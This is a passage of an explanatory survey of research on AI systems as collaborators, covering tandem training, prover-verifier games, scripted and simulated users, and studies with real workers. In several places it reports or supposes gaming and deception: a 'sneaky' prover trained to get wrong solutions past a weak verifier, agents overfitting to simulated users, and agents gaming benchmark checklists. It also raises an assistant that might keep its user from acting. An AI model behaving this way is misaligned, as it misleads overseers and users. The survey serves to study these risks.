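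The notation may instead have disappeared because the senior learned to copy the junior's style, whether or not the notation had ever confused the junior. In the main experiments, training made every word of a successful solution more likely, including the junior's. The revised version weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the junior's words still counted a fifth as much as the senior's.

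In another set of runs, the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, while the senior still read each problem in English. The senior switched from English to the junior's language within 50 updates, or 80 for Bulgarian. It adapted well to the junior, but an English speaker would find the retrained model much harder to use. Tandem training makes a model easier for its training partner to follow, and other readers benefit only if they resemble that partner.

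### Competition math with a frozen copy

Jiao and colleagues combined tandem training with GRPO and called the result Tandem RLVR. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small but much more recent model, on about 40,000 competition math problems. The senior and the junior began as identical copies, but only the senior learned, so the skill gap between them developed during training.

The researchers kept the coin flips at word boundaries because, if the flips came only at the ends of sentences, the senior could write nearly the whole solution itself by not ending its sentences. The training would then turn back into ordinary GRPO. The senior can't avoid starting new words without becoming incoherent. Formulas can run on for a long time without a space, though, so the researchers added another flip after 32 tokens without a word boundary.

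They also removed the junior's words from the learning signal, which deals with the worry about copying. The quantity that training minimizes is

L = −E[ Σ Aₜ · log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum covers only the tokens that the senior wrote. Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability that the senior gave to that token after reading everything before it. Aₜ is positive if the joint solution did better than the average of its group and negative if it did worse. E stands for the average over many solutions. (The full version also limits how far one update can move the model.) The junior's words affect the loss only by changing what the senior reads and whether the answer comes out right.

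Jiao and colleagues compared this senior with one trained by ordinary GRPO. They also tried to keep a model close to the junior more directly, by training it alone with a penalty whenever its next-token probabilities differed from the junior's. They tested a weak penalty and one a hundred times stronger.

All the seniors then took four sets of competition problems, first alone and then with the junior. In the joint test, the two models took turns, switching at every blank line, which roughly marks a step in the reasoning. The scores use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are right, the estimate is

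pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two right answers in eight attempts, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%. The table gives average pass@4 in percent. Its last column measures how badly the junior predicts the senior's words, so lower is better.

| Training | Alone | With the junior | Share of solo score kept | Junior's prediction error |
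|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 200 steps | 55.6 | 52.4 | 94.3 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, 120 steps | 53.1 | 50.6 | 95.2 | 0.114 |
| GRPO with weak penalty | 55.2 | 52.1 | 94.3 | 0.131 |
| GRPO with strong penalty | 50.2 | 49.2 | 98.0 | 0.114 |
| Tandem RLVR, 120 steps | 54.9 | 54.7 | 99.8 | 0.118 |

Working alone, the tandem senior did about as well as the best GRPO senior. When the junior wrote half of the steps, the tandem senior kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for GRPO. The tandem senior had trained with handoffs between words, so the result also shows that the skill carried over to longer turns.

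Those percentages make the difference look larger than it is. The tandem senior led by 2.3 points in joint performance, and its lower solo score slightly raises its percentage. Measured against GRPO's solo score, it kept 98.5%. The lead is probably real, because it was 1.9 points (p = 0.01, one-sided) in tests comparing the two seniors problem by problem, which covered all but the largest of the four problem sets. When a coin flip at each blank line decided which model continued, the average lead at pass@8 fell from 3.1 points to 1.6.

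Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who reads one solution and can't tell whether it is right. The lead on pass@1 was 1.4 points on the same three sets. The published margins of error come from resampling the test problems, so they don't include any variation between training runs.

In the two GRPO rows, the solo score rose by 2.4 points between steps 120 and 200, and the score with the junior rose by 1.8. The extra solo training therefore seems to have made the model a better partner too, though it improved the solo score more. Both gains are about the size of the margin of error. They are consistent with capability carrying over to partnership with some loss, and there is no sign that the training made the team worse.

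The direct penalty worked less well. At the weak setting, it changed almost nothing. At the strong setting, the senior kept 98% of its solo score when working with the junior, but that solo score had fallen by more than five points, and the joint score was the lowest of all. Jiao and colleagues think this is because the penalty applies to solutions the senior writes by itself, so it discourages unfamiliar wording everywhere, but the senior gets no feedback on what happens when the junior takes over. A penalty between the two settings might have done better, since they differ by a factor of one hundred.

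### Whether the junior can predict the senior

Jiao and colleagues also measured whether the senior's reasoning had become more legible to the junior. Their main measure, in the last column of the table, is cross-entropy. The junior reads the senior's solution from left to right and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the junior assigned to the token the senior actually wrote. A value of 0.129 corresponds to a typical probability of 87.9%, and 0.118 to 88.9%.

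That is a small improvement, and stopping GRPO early achieved slightly more. After 120 steps, ordinary GRPO was at 0.114 and Tandem RLVR was at 0.118. GRPO was also less capable at that point, which suggests that tandem training gave a better combination of ability and predictability. The handoff result is stronger evidence for tandem training, because the tandem senior kept a clearly larger share of its solo score than either GRPO version.

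Another measure adds up, at each position, the probability that both models give to the same tokens. This overlap was 97.2% with tandem training, compared with 95.7% with GRPO. The models' overall word choice also stayed closer with tandem training. GRPO made its senior use more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while the tandem senior used more connecting phrases such as "This gives".

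The lower prediction error came almost entirely from steps that make sense only after reading the earlier ones, such as "So L=3 works." On steps that make sense on their own, the two seniors were about equally predictable. A language model sorted the steps into these two groups, and a crude rule based on a step's first word and punctuation gave nearly the same result. Someone taking over from the senior would plausibly also have the most trouble at steps that depend on earlier ones.

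A senior's work can be easier for the junior to continue without being easier to predict. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the junior's prediction error was the same for both seniors, but tandem training had its largest lead in joint performance there, 6.6 points at pass@8.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues had earlier used a weaker model as a judge instead of a co-writer. In their prover-verifier game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions, and a small model (the verifier) estimates whether each one is correct. The researchers sometimes instruct the prover to be helpful and reward it for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and at other times instruct it to be sneaky and reward it for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. They then train the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeat the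 cycle.

Training includes a sneaky role because a model rewarded only for convincing the verifier could learn to persuade without being right. Ideally, the result is complete, meaning the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions, and sound, meaning no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Real models only come close to this ideal.

The contractors with the 45-second limit also judged these solutions. Over successive rounds they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, and by the end they found it as easy to follow as the original model's. This is direct evidence that training against a small model can help people. But the verifier had to be the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that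 were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier's size caused these problems, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings.

The legible model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a gap Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the tax arose because the model had to solve the problem and justify its answer in the same text. They suggested training a second model to rewrite the first one's reasoning.

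Kim and Lee trained a solver for accuracy alone and then a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. Their version of the original prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%, but they acknowledge that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the difference.

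The study did not test the translations on people. Training required only that a translation end in the same answer as the original, so it may describe different steps from the ones the solver took. This doesn't matter to a reader who wants to check the answer, but it does matter to someone who takes over halfway, because she has to continue the solver's unfinished work, and any account she gets of that work may not match it.

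### From a junior model to a person

The only people in any of these training experiments were the contractors who judged solutions for Kirchner and colleagues. In both tandem studies the juniors were language models, and in the second the junior was the model the senior started from. Training the senior to write text that this junior can easily continue therefore partly means keeping its writing close to what it was before. A person may find different things difficult, and might well prefer the headings and bold labels that GRPO encouraged.

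Jiao and colleagues also warn that joint success doesn't establish that the junior understands the senior's reasoning. The two models alternate until the problem is solved, so the senior gets many chances to repair the junior's mistakes, and tandem training gives it a lot of practice at this. The junior may also solve parts of the problem by itself. Better repairs by the senior or more independent work by the junior would raise the joint score without making the senior's reasoning any clearer.

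Roytburg and colleagues' method could help separate these explanations. The junior would have to finish alone from the point where the senior stopped, so the senior could no longer correct its mistakes. If the junior did better after the tandem senior's first half than after the GRPO senior's, that would show that the tandem senior leaves work that is easier to continue. Such work would be enough for many purposes, but a person who must defend the result to a client or a court also needs to understand it.

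The effect of the skill gap is also uncertain. In both tandem studies the senior was only moderately better than the junior, and in the verifier work training failed when the gap was very large. A frontier model may be much further ahead of an ordinary user in some fields and behind in others. Jiao and colleagues would like to train with juniors that match particular levels of human skill. Maia fills this role in chess, but the researchers say general-purpose language models have no equivalent yet.

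### What compatibility costs

How much solo ability a model loses in becoming a better partner depends heavily on the method. The original prover-verifier game lowered accuracy by about 20 points, and the strong penalty lowered it by five. The translator and Tandem RLVR reduced it by almost nothing. Hamade and colleagues' chess agents lost badly to Leela when playing alone, but that now looks more like a result of how they built those agents than a general rule.

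Tandem RLVR also suggests that a model doesn't need some of the strange habits it picks up in ordinary training. Its senior solved about as many problems as the senior trained with GRPO, but its word choice had drifted 37% less from the junior's by one standard measure. This result comes from one small model on competition math, and it doesn't show that all of the drift is unnecessary. The margin of error could also hide a drop of two or three points in the senior's score.

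Tandem RLVR took modestly longer to train than GRPO, 9.4 hours compared with 7.8. Running two models at once roughly halves the speed at which they write solutions, but Tandem RLVR reached its best version in fewer steps. The GRPO senior's solo score was 0.7 points higher, so a developer who compared only solo scores would have had no reason to train for longer.

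## Measuring collaboration with scripted users, simulated users and real people

A developer who tests models only on their own will miss gains like those from tandem training. Measuring these gains requires testing the model with a partner, which could be a script, a language model playing a person, or a real person. Scripts and language models are cheap enough to use on every version of a system, and Kulveit and colleagues would save real participants for systems close to release. That plan works only if tests with scripts and language models rank systems in the same order as tests with people.

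### A user who follows a script

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents behave when a user takes part in the work. Its benchmark has 101 jobs, such as cleaning a dataset or setting up a network service, which agents do by typing commands on a computer. Each job has two versions. In one, the agent gets complete instructions and works alone. In the other, a scripted user starts with an incomplete request, then supplies missing details, corrects the agent, changes the requirements and approves or refuses risky steps. Both versions use the same automatic check to determine whether the finished work is acceptable.

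In each script, the user holds back about 16 pieces of information, and six situations test the agent's conduct. For example, the user might state something that the files contradict, slip a large unrelated change into a casual request, or ask the agent to package a folder that contains sensitive files. A language model, GLM-5.3, plays the user and decides when to deliver each line. It must quote word for word the lines that set up a test, and it may not hint at the right response or approve a choice that the script doesn't cover.

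The situations belong to five dimensions of collaboration:

- Understandability: whether the user can follow the agent's plans, progress and results.
- Steerability: whether the user can interrupt and redirect the agent, and whether it keeps to earlier constraints.
- Observation and recovery: whether the agent checks that its actions worked, and recovers when they didn't.
- Trust calibration: whether the agent is honest about risks, limits and unfinished work.
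- Safety and risk awareness: whether the agent leaves the user in control of dangerous or unauthorized actions.

Claude Opus 4.8 judges the agent against a checklist, using the transcript and records of the agent's files. The agent handles a situation correctly only if it passes every item that applies. It then gets 1 for that type of situation if it handled at least 75% of the cases correctly, and 0 otherwise. Averages of these ones and zeros give a score for each dimension, and the average of the five is the collaboration score, S. Liu and colleagues multiply it by R, the share of jobs the agent completes with the scripted user:

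joint score = R × S

The 75% threshold makes S a coarse measure. An agent that handled every type of situation correctly 74% of the time would score 0, while one at 75% would score 100%. With only about a dozen jobs for each type, one or two lucky runs can determine whether an agent gets credit for that type.

Liu and colleagues tested eleven models, each in three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and a research agent called Terminus-2. In Claude Code, the average pass rate was 47.4% when the agent worked alone and 46.8% when it worked with the user. But with the user, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. Liu and colleagues conclude that interaction changes which jobs an agent can do.

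Some of that reshuffling would happen without a user, because agents don't always get the same result twice. Suppose an agent has a 76% chance of finishing each job in one half of the set and a 24% chance in the other half. Two solo runs of the same job would then have different outcomes about 36% of the time, as often as the solo and interactive runs did. Measuring the user's effect would therefore require a second round of solo runs.

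The difference between the two pass rates measures how much worse an agent does when it gets its instructions in installments, with interruptions. It doesn't measure uplift or synergy either, because the scripted user does none of the work and knows nothing that the solo agent wasn't told at the start. On average, agents completed about as many jobs with the scripted user as alone, although with the scripted user they typically made between 1.4 and 3.6 times as many tool calls, depending on the model, and had ten hours to finish instead of six.

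A scripted user is most useful for finding particular weaknesses, because it puts every agent in the same situations. The models followed a series of changed requests correctly in 98.8% of cases, but kept to a constraint from early in the conversation in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions correctly in 29.3%. When they broke an early constraint, the fault was nearly always in the finished work. In about half of those cases where the judge could also assess what the agent had told the user, its communication was faultless, so a user who read only the messages would have thought the agent had understood.

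### Whether success and collaboration diverge

Liu and colleagues say that task success "diverges sharply" from collaboration quality, citing as part of their evidence that 91.0% of successful runs with the user still failed at least one collaboration check. But each run contains several checks, so this figure can be high even if an agent passes most of them. If the six planted situations were the only checks and an agent handled each correctly 67% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail at least one in 91% of runs. An agent that was right 90% of the time would still fail at least one in 47%. The 91% is a reason to look for the weak points, but it doesn't show that successful runs involve worse collaboration than unsuccessful ones.

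The joint score can't show a divergence either. It multiplies task success (R) by a collaboration score (S) of at most 1, so it can never be higher than R. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex completed 58.5% of jobs alone and 49.5% with the user, a fall of 9 points. Multiplying 49.5% by its collaboration score of 17.1% lowered the result by another 41 points, to a joint score of 8.5%. Even a model with an excellent collaboration score of 80% would lose a fifth of its task success in this calculation.

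Rank correlation is a better test of whether the models that do best alone also collaborate best, because it compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published results for the 11 models.

| Harness | Solo success and success with the scripted user | Solo success and collaboration score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.86 | 0.75 |
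| Codex | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Terminus-2 | 0.79 | −0.05 |

One entry behind these figures must be wrong. The published collaboration score for the model Hy3 in Codex is 2.0%, but its joint score of 8.4% and task success of 27.7% imply a collaboration score of about 30%. Using 30% lowers the Codex correlation from 0.36 to 0.28.

In all three harnesses, models that completed more jobs alone generally completed more with the user too. This supports the claim that capability carries over, at least when the user is a script and the measure is finished work. Solo success predicted conduct well in Claude Code, weakly in Codex and not at all in Terminus-2. Eleven models are too few to be confident about these differences, since the margin of error on the Codex figure runs from about −0.3 to 0.8.

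Individual models show a divergence more clearly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 57.4% of jobs with the user in Claude Code and 54.5% in Terminus-2, but its collaboration score fell from 53.5% to 14.6%, so the harness must have made a large difference to how it behaved towards the user. GPT-5.6 Sol had low collaboration scores in all three harnesses, even in Codex, where it completed more jobs alone than all but one other model. "Diverges sharply" is a fair description of these cases but not of the 11 models in Claude Code.

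It is less clear that a higher collaboration score means a better partner for a person, because nobody has compared the scores with real users' experience. GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, which act as user and judge, are also among the 11 models tested. A third of the checklist's 1,658 items use evidence from the agent's files and environment, which gives some protection against a biased judge. An audit found no harmful departure from the script in 98.0% of the runs it covered, but a language model did the audit too.

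A scripted user is also unusually persistent. GLM-5.3 has to continue until it has delivered every detail and set up every test, whereas a real customer might lose patience, forget a requirement or accept poor work. This persistence makes the test repeatable. Running both versions three times for every model and harness took about 20,000 runs, none of which required a human user.

### Language models standing in for people

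Looser tests give a language model a goal and have it improvise the user's side of the conversation. τ-bench, a widely used example, covers customer service. The agent might have to change a flight booking while following the airline's rules, and a program then checks whether the airline's database contains the right entries.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people recruited on Prolific. The agent and the 165 tasks stayed the same, and three separate groups of people covered every task. The researchers compared these conversations with those of 31 language models playing the same customers.

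The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people, so the researchers call the simulations an "easy mode". Simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to object.

To measure the resemblance, Zhou and colleagues counted features of the conversations, such as polite phrases, repeated information and accusations. If M is how often a feature occurs with a simulated customer and H is how often it occurs with people, the match is

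100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulator that shows a feature half as often as people do scores 67 for that feature. The overall index, which runs from 0 to 100, averages these scores with measures of task success and user ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Because the comparison uses average rates, a simulator could score well on conduct without producing any conversation that a person might have had.

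The index score doesn't show that simulators match people better on some parts than on others. On communication style, groups of people scored 87 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored only 61. On the agent's success rate across tasks of different difficulty, groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 points on average, and GPT-4o as the customer was off by 9.6, which is within the margin of error. A good simulator may be enough to estimate an agent's approximate success rate, but it isn't a reliable way to learn how the agent deals with an annoyed or confused customer.

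*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors. The study used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, which were defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans in the study on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

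Task selection probably explains some of the first gap. An agent with a 20% chance of success will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and will then seem to improve with any new customer, human or simulated. This doesn't explain why people did worse than simulated customers on the moderately hard tasks, but each of these figures comes from only three tasks.

The simulation's errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would miss much of the difference in how well the agent serves the two groups.

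The choice of simulator can change the result. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and got a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two companies testing the same agent could therefore report scores about 9 points apart just because they used different simulators.

Neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents in the wrong order. Both kept the agent the same and changed the user, but a developer needs to compare several agents with the same kind of user. If cooperative customers raised every agent's score by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same. It would change if they mostly helped agents that can't cope with vague requests, since an agent that asks good questions would lose its advantage. Researchers would have to test several agents with both real people and simulated users to find out.

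### Training a better stand-in

Chang and colleagues tried to make simulated users more realistic by training a simulator on real conversations from their ChatBench study, in which people used a chatbot to answer benchmark questions. The simulator, a version of GPT-4o, is given a question and writes the user's first message. After each reply from the chatbot, it either writes another message or submits an answer. They trained it on the conversations for 60% of the questions and tested it on the remaining questions, simulating ten conversations for each.

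The table gives the correlation between each method's accuracy estimates for single questions and the accuracy of real people using the same chatbot.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's solo score, free-text answers | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points. Before training, the simulator predicted joint performance less well than the chatbot's solo score, which requires no simulated user. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it overestimated joint performance. The solo score is also the fairer baseline for the trained simulator, whose correlation was 14 points higher than the solo score's for GPT-4o and only 4 points higher for Llama.

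The simulator was tested on new questions, but with the same two chatbots that people had used in its training conversations. The test therefore doesn't show how well the simulator would predict people's performance with a new model, which is what that model's developer wants to know. If the new model asked clarifying questions, for example, people would respond in ways that hardly occur in the training data.

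A more capable language model does not reliably make a better simulated user. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that some of the models most heavily trained to be helpful assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are among the least realistic users. A much smaller model trained to simulate users scored 93.2 on the part of Zhou and colleagues' index that covers reactions to the agent, almost matching people. But Zhou and colleagues tested four models built to simulate users or human-like behavior, and none beat the best general-purpose models overall. Specialized training can help, but it has to suit the situation the developer wants to simulate.

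### People doing paid work

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 93 American freelancers work with AI agents on 165 tasks from fields such as law, consulting and health care. The freelancers averaged 9.6 years of experience and worked on tasks matched to their occupations. The researchers randomly assigned one of five agents to each session and paid $20 per finished task. In 386 sessions, the freelancers produced spreadsheets, slides, reports and other files, which two AI agents graded from 0 to 100.

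A simple average for each agent would be unfair if one agent happened to get the better workers. The researchers therefore adapted a method that online games use to rate players in teams:

y = s_A + s_H + ε

Here y is the grade, s_A is the agent's contribution, s_H is the worker's contribution and ε is noise. If a worker gets 85 with one agent and 75 with another, the gap is evidence about the difference between the agents, because her own skill is the same in both sessions. Workers who use several agents therefore let the method compare all the agents and separate one that performs well from one that had good partners. The method assumes that the two contributions are additive, so it can't capture a worker who does unusually well with one agent.

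The table compares the ratings, which subtract a margin for uncertainty, with the grades three of the agents got when working alone. The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Agent | Underlying model | Rating with people | Solo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | – |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
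| Manus | Manus 1.6 Lite | 71.2 | – |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The three agents with solo scores ranked in the opposite order when they worked with people. Codex also led Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified and two other public benchmarks. Because the people were experienced and the tasks resembled their own work, this is some of the best available evidence that solo scores can rank current types of agents in the wrong order.

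The reversal is still far from conclusive. Three agents would come out in exactly reversed order one time in six by chance, and these three were closely matched, with solo scores within 2.3 points of each other. Shao and colleagues put the probability that Claude Code is a better partner than Codex above 99.9%, but that figure relies on a standard error of about 0.16 points for each agent. With roughly 77 sessions per agent, this implies that grades vary by only about 1.4 points once the model has allowed for the worker and the agent, which is hard to believe of open-ended work graded on a 100-point scale. The researchers' resampling gives a more realistic idea of the uncertainty. When they redrew the sessions at random 10,000 times, Claude Cowork came first in 71% of the draws and Claude Code in 23%.

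The graders were Gemini CLI and Claude Code, which may have favored work by agents built on their own models. Averaging their scores reduces this bias, but Codex could still be at a disadvantage because it was not a grader. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because Gemini CLI was also a grader and came last.

Claude Cowork and Claude Code use the same model and much the same software, but Cowork has a graphical interface for people who aren't programmers. Its higher rating suggests that the interface affects how useful a model is. A score for the model working alone can't reflect this, because it would be the same for both agents.

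Workers also differed a lot. The quarter with the highest ratings produced better work than the same agent alone in 74% of comparisons, while the lowest quarter did so in 27%. Part of that gap reflects luck, because Shao and colleagues rated the workers on the same sessions used in the comparisons, so someone who was lucky in them would land in the top group. Sending more messages was not associated with better results, but the number of skilled behaviors in a session, counted from a list Anthropic had drawn up, had a correlation of 0.26 with the grade.

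CollabSkill has no sessions in which people did the tasks without AI, so it can't measure uplift. Adding them would have raised the cost, though payments came to only about $7,900, including prizes. At the same rate, one session for every combination of RealCLI's 101 jobs, 11 models and three harnesses would cost about $67,000. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford that, but it would have to wait for people to finish the work and couldn't repeat it for dozens of training runs.

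### A puzzle that needs both partners

A test with people can also show how a collaboration breaks down. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) adapted a puzzle from research on human conversation. A helper sees a pattern of four pieces and gives instructions to a worker, who has to rebuild it from a set of 24 similar-looking pieces. Each has information the other needs, so neither can solve the puzzle alone.

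Forty people in Britain each exchanged typed messages with GPT-4.1 to solve a practice puzzle and then four more. Half of the people were helpers and half were workers. In half of the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's progress. Pairs of people usually improve at such tasks as they settle on short names for the pieces, and they usually talk more when the helper can't see the work.

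Pairs with the shared picture of the work were more likely to rebuild the pattern exactly (p < 0.001). But accuracy didn't improve over the four puzzles, with or without the picture. Pairs without it didn't write significantly more, and they asked for fewer clarifications and corrected fewer misunderstandings than pairs with it. In one exchange, a person asked whether a piece was in the right place, and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went straight on to the next instruction. In another, it didn't carry a correction over to the next puzzle, so the person had to repeat it.

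Some people changed how they referred to the pieces to suit the model. As a worker, GPT-4.1 sometimes mentioned the identification numbers that its software used for the pieces, and these people then gave instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The instructions were precise, but people had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. A score for finished puzzles would not record this extra work.

RealCLI's scripted user would be unlikely to reveal that people stop checking when they can't see the work, because its instructions force it to carry on. A simulated user might reveal it, but only if it had learned to give up in the same way. The puzzle study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1, an older model. Because the study used one model and no solo score was possible, it can't show whether benchmark scores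 predict anything about this kind of work. Repeating it with several newer models would be cheap, since paying 40 people £12.50 an hour for half an hour cost £250.

### Asking users what they think

With user ratings, researchers seem to avoid having to define good collaboration. After each τ-bench conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the agent had succeeded, how efficient and human-like it was, whether it asked too many questions, how much effort answering took and whether they would use it again. The benchmark's pass-or-fail score was largely unrelated to how highly people rated the interaction. An agent gets the same score for granting a request as for correctly explaining why the airline's rules forbid it, and the score doesn't reflect how tedious the conversation was.

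Simulated users can't supply these ratings reliably. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. When developers use a language model both to play the customer and to grade the result, the test is too easy and the grades are too high.

Real users' ratings can also mislead. The programmers in METR's study thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In Shao and colleagues' study, workers' trust in AI agents to work without oversight rose by 1.03 points among the less skilled half and by 0.16 among the more skilled half, even though the less skilled half got less out of working with the agents. Some of them may have started with less trust, and rising trust is reasonable if an agent is better at the job than its user. But a developer who maximized trust would be rewarded for impressing the users who are probably least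 able to judge the work.

Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing customers, so they were not affected if the agent booked the wrong flight. People who bear the consequences might rate a pleasant but careless agent much lower, especially if they took the survey after discovering the mistake.

### When the interactive test becomes the target

Replacing a solo benchmark with an interactive one doesn't remove the incentive to optimize the score. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports training agents with simulated users set to different temperatures. Temperature controls how much a language model's wording varies. An agent trained with a low-temperature user, whose messages were very predictable, adapted to that user's habits. It kept scoring well with that user throughout training while its real ability to do the tasks declined. An agent trained with a more varied user did not decline this way.

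More varied wording helps only partly, because a model playing the user can vary its phrasing and still be more patient and better organized than most people. An agent could learn to depend on that patience. Changing the simulator's temperature would not expose this dependence, and testing with a different simulator might not either. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with learned simulators, warns that simulators from different model families may share the same biases. It leaves open whether the agents' gains carry over to people. It also says that higher rewards do not guarantee that users benefit, particularly in persuasion tasks, where the agent's goal may conflict with the user's interests.

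A simulated user can also learn to exploit the test used to train it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes training a simulated user to produce conversations that a second model, trained to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, classifies as real. When the second model was trained only once, the simulator learned to exploit its weaknesses and ended up easier to recognize as artificial. Retraining the second model during the simulator's training prevented this, but a gap between simulated and real conversations remained.

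Developers may train agents to pass a scripted benchmark's checklist. RealCLI's templates specify the situation and the expected behavior, such as asking for confirmation before an irreversible step. An agent could pass many of these checks by learning to ask for confirmation constantly. The benchmark has a few safeguards, including checks that the agent doesn't write a long plan for a trivial task and that it adjusts how often it reports progress. But unlike the scripted user, a person who had to approve every small step would probably stop reading the requests.

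Tests with people are harder to exploit because developers can't run them thousands of times. They can still mislead a developer who uses them to choose among many versions. Suppose 20 versions of a system are equally good partners, and a test with people measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The highest score will be about 5.6 points too high on average, by luck. Retesting the chosen version with new participants would remove this error, but a developer who keeps picking new winners from the retests will bring it back.

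## Design principles for assistive AI

The evidence supports six design principles for assistive AI, some much more strongly than others. Each has drawbacks, and in some cases a designer should ignore it.

An invented example shows what these principles mean in practice. An analyst at a garden furniture company is revising next year's sales forecast with an AI assistant. The forecast currently totals £10 million, with £4 million from the north and £6 million from the south. The southern figure includes £1.2 million from a new shop due to open in January. At the start, she tells the assistant to leave the northern figures alone because the company's bank has already approved them. Halfway through, she learns that the shop won't open until July.

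### Optimize the joint result over the whole interaction

An analyst tells an assistant that a new garden furniture shop will now open in July and asks for an updated sales forecast. An assistant trained to produce replies that look good by themselves will probably subtract half of the shop's £1.2 million in annual sales and return a finished forecast of £9.4 million. But people buy garden furniture in spring and early summer. If three-quarters of a shop's annual sales come before July, the right total is £9.1 million. A reply that only asked how sales vary by season would have looked less helpful but led to a better forecast.

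Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that human raters prefer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that rewarding single replies discourages clarifying questions, and that raters who miss a mistake end up rewarding it. They favor a different setup called an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal. The best assistant for a given person is the one that maximizes

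J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

θ is the goal, sₜ is the situation at step t, and hₜ and aₜ are the person's and the assistant's actions. R is the shared reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. E is the average over possible goals and ways the interaction could go. The assistant can use everything it has observed, but not θ. The reward depends on the person's true goal, not her rating, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling her. Asking her a question increases the total reward whenever the answer adds more reward in later steps than is lost by asking.

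Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help a person build houses in the game Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see the intended house, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct block earned a point and each wrong one lost a point. A standard learning method failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. It built slightly more when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own work could be dangerous, since it might learn to keep the person from acting so that it could do the work instead.

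The full method predicts the goal and the person's next actions separately, then plans ahead using both predictions. In a user study, participants rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the method's assistant than when they worked alone. When a participant broke one or two blocks that the assistant had misplaced, it often removed the other misplaced blocks by itself. But each participant built the same house every time, so the study didn't test what happens when the goal changes halfway.

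Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow the goal to change between rounds. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then learns the reward they both received. The researchers measure what the two lose through imperfect cooperation as

assistance regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (reward earned)

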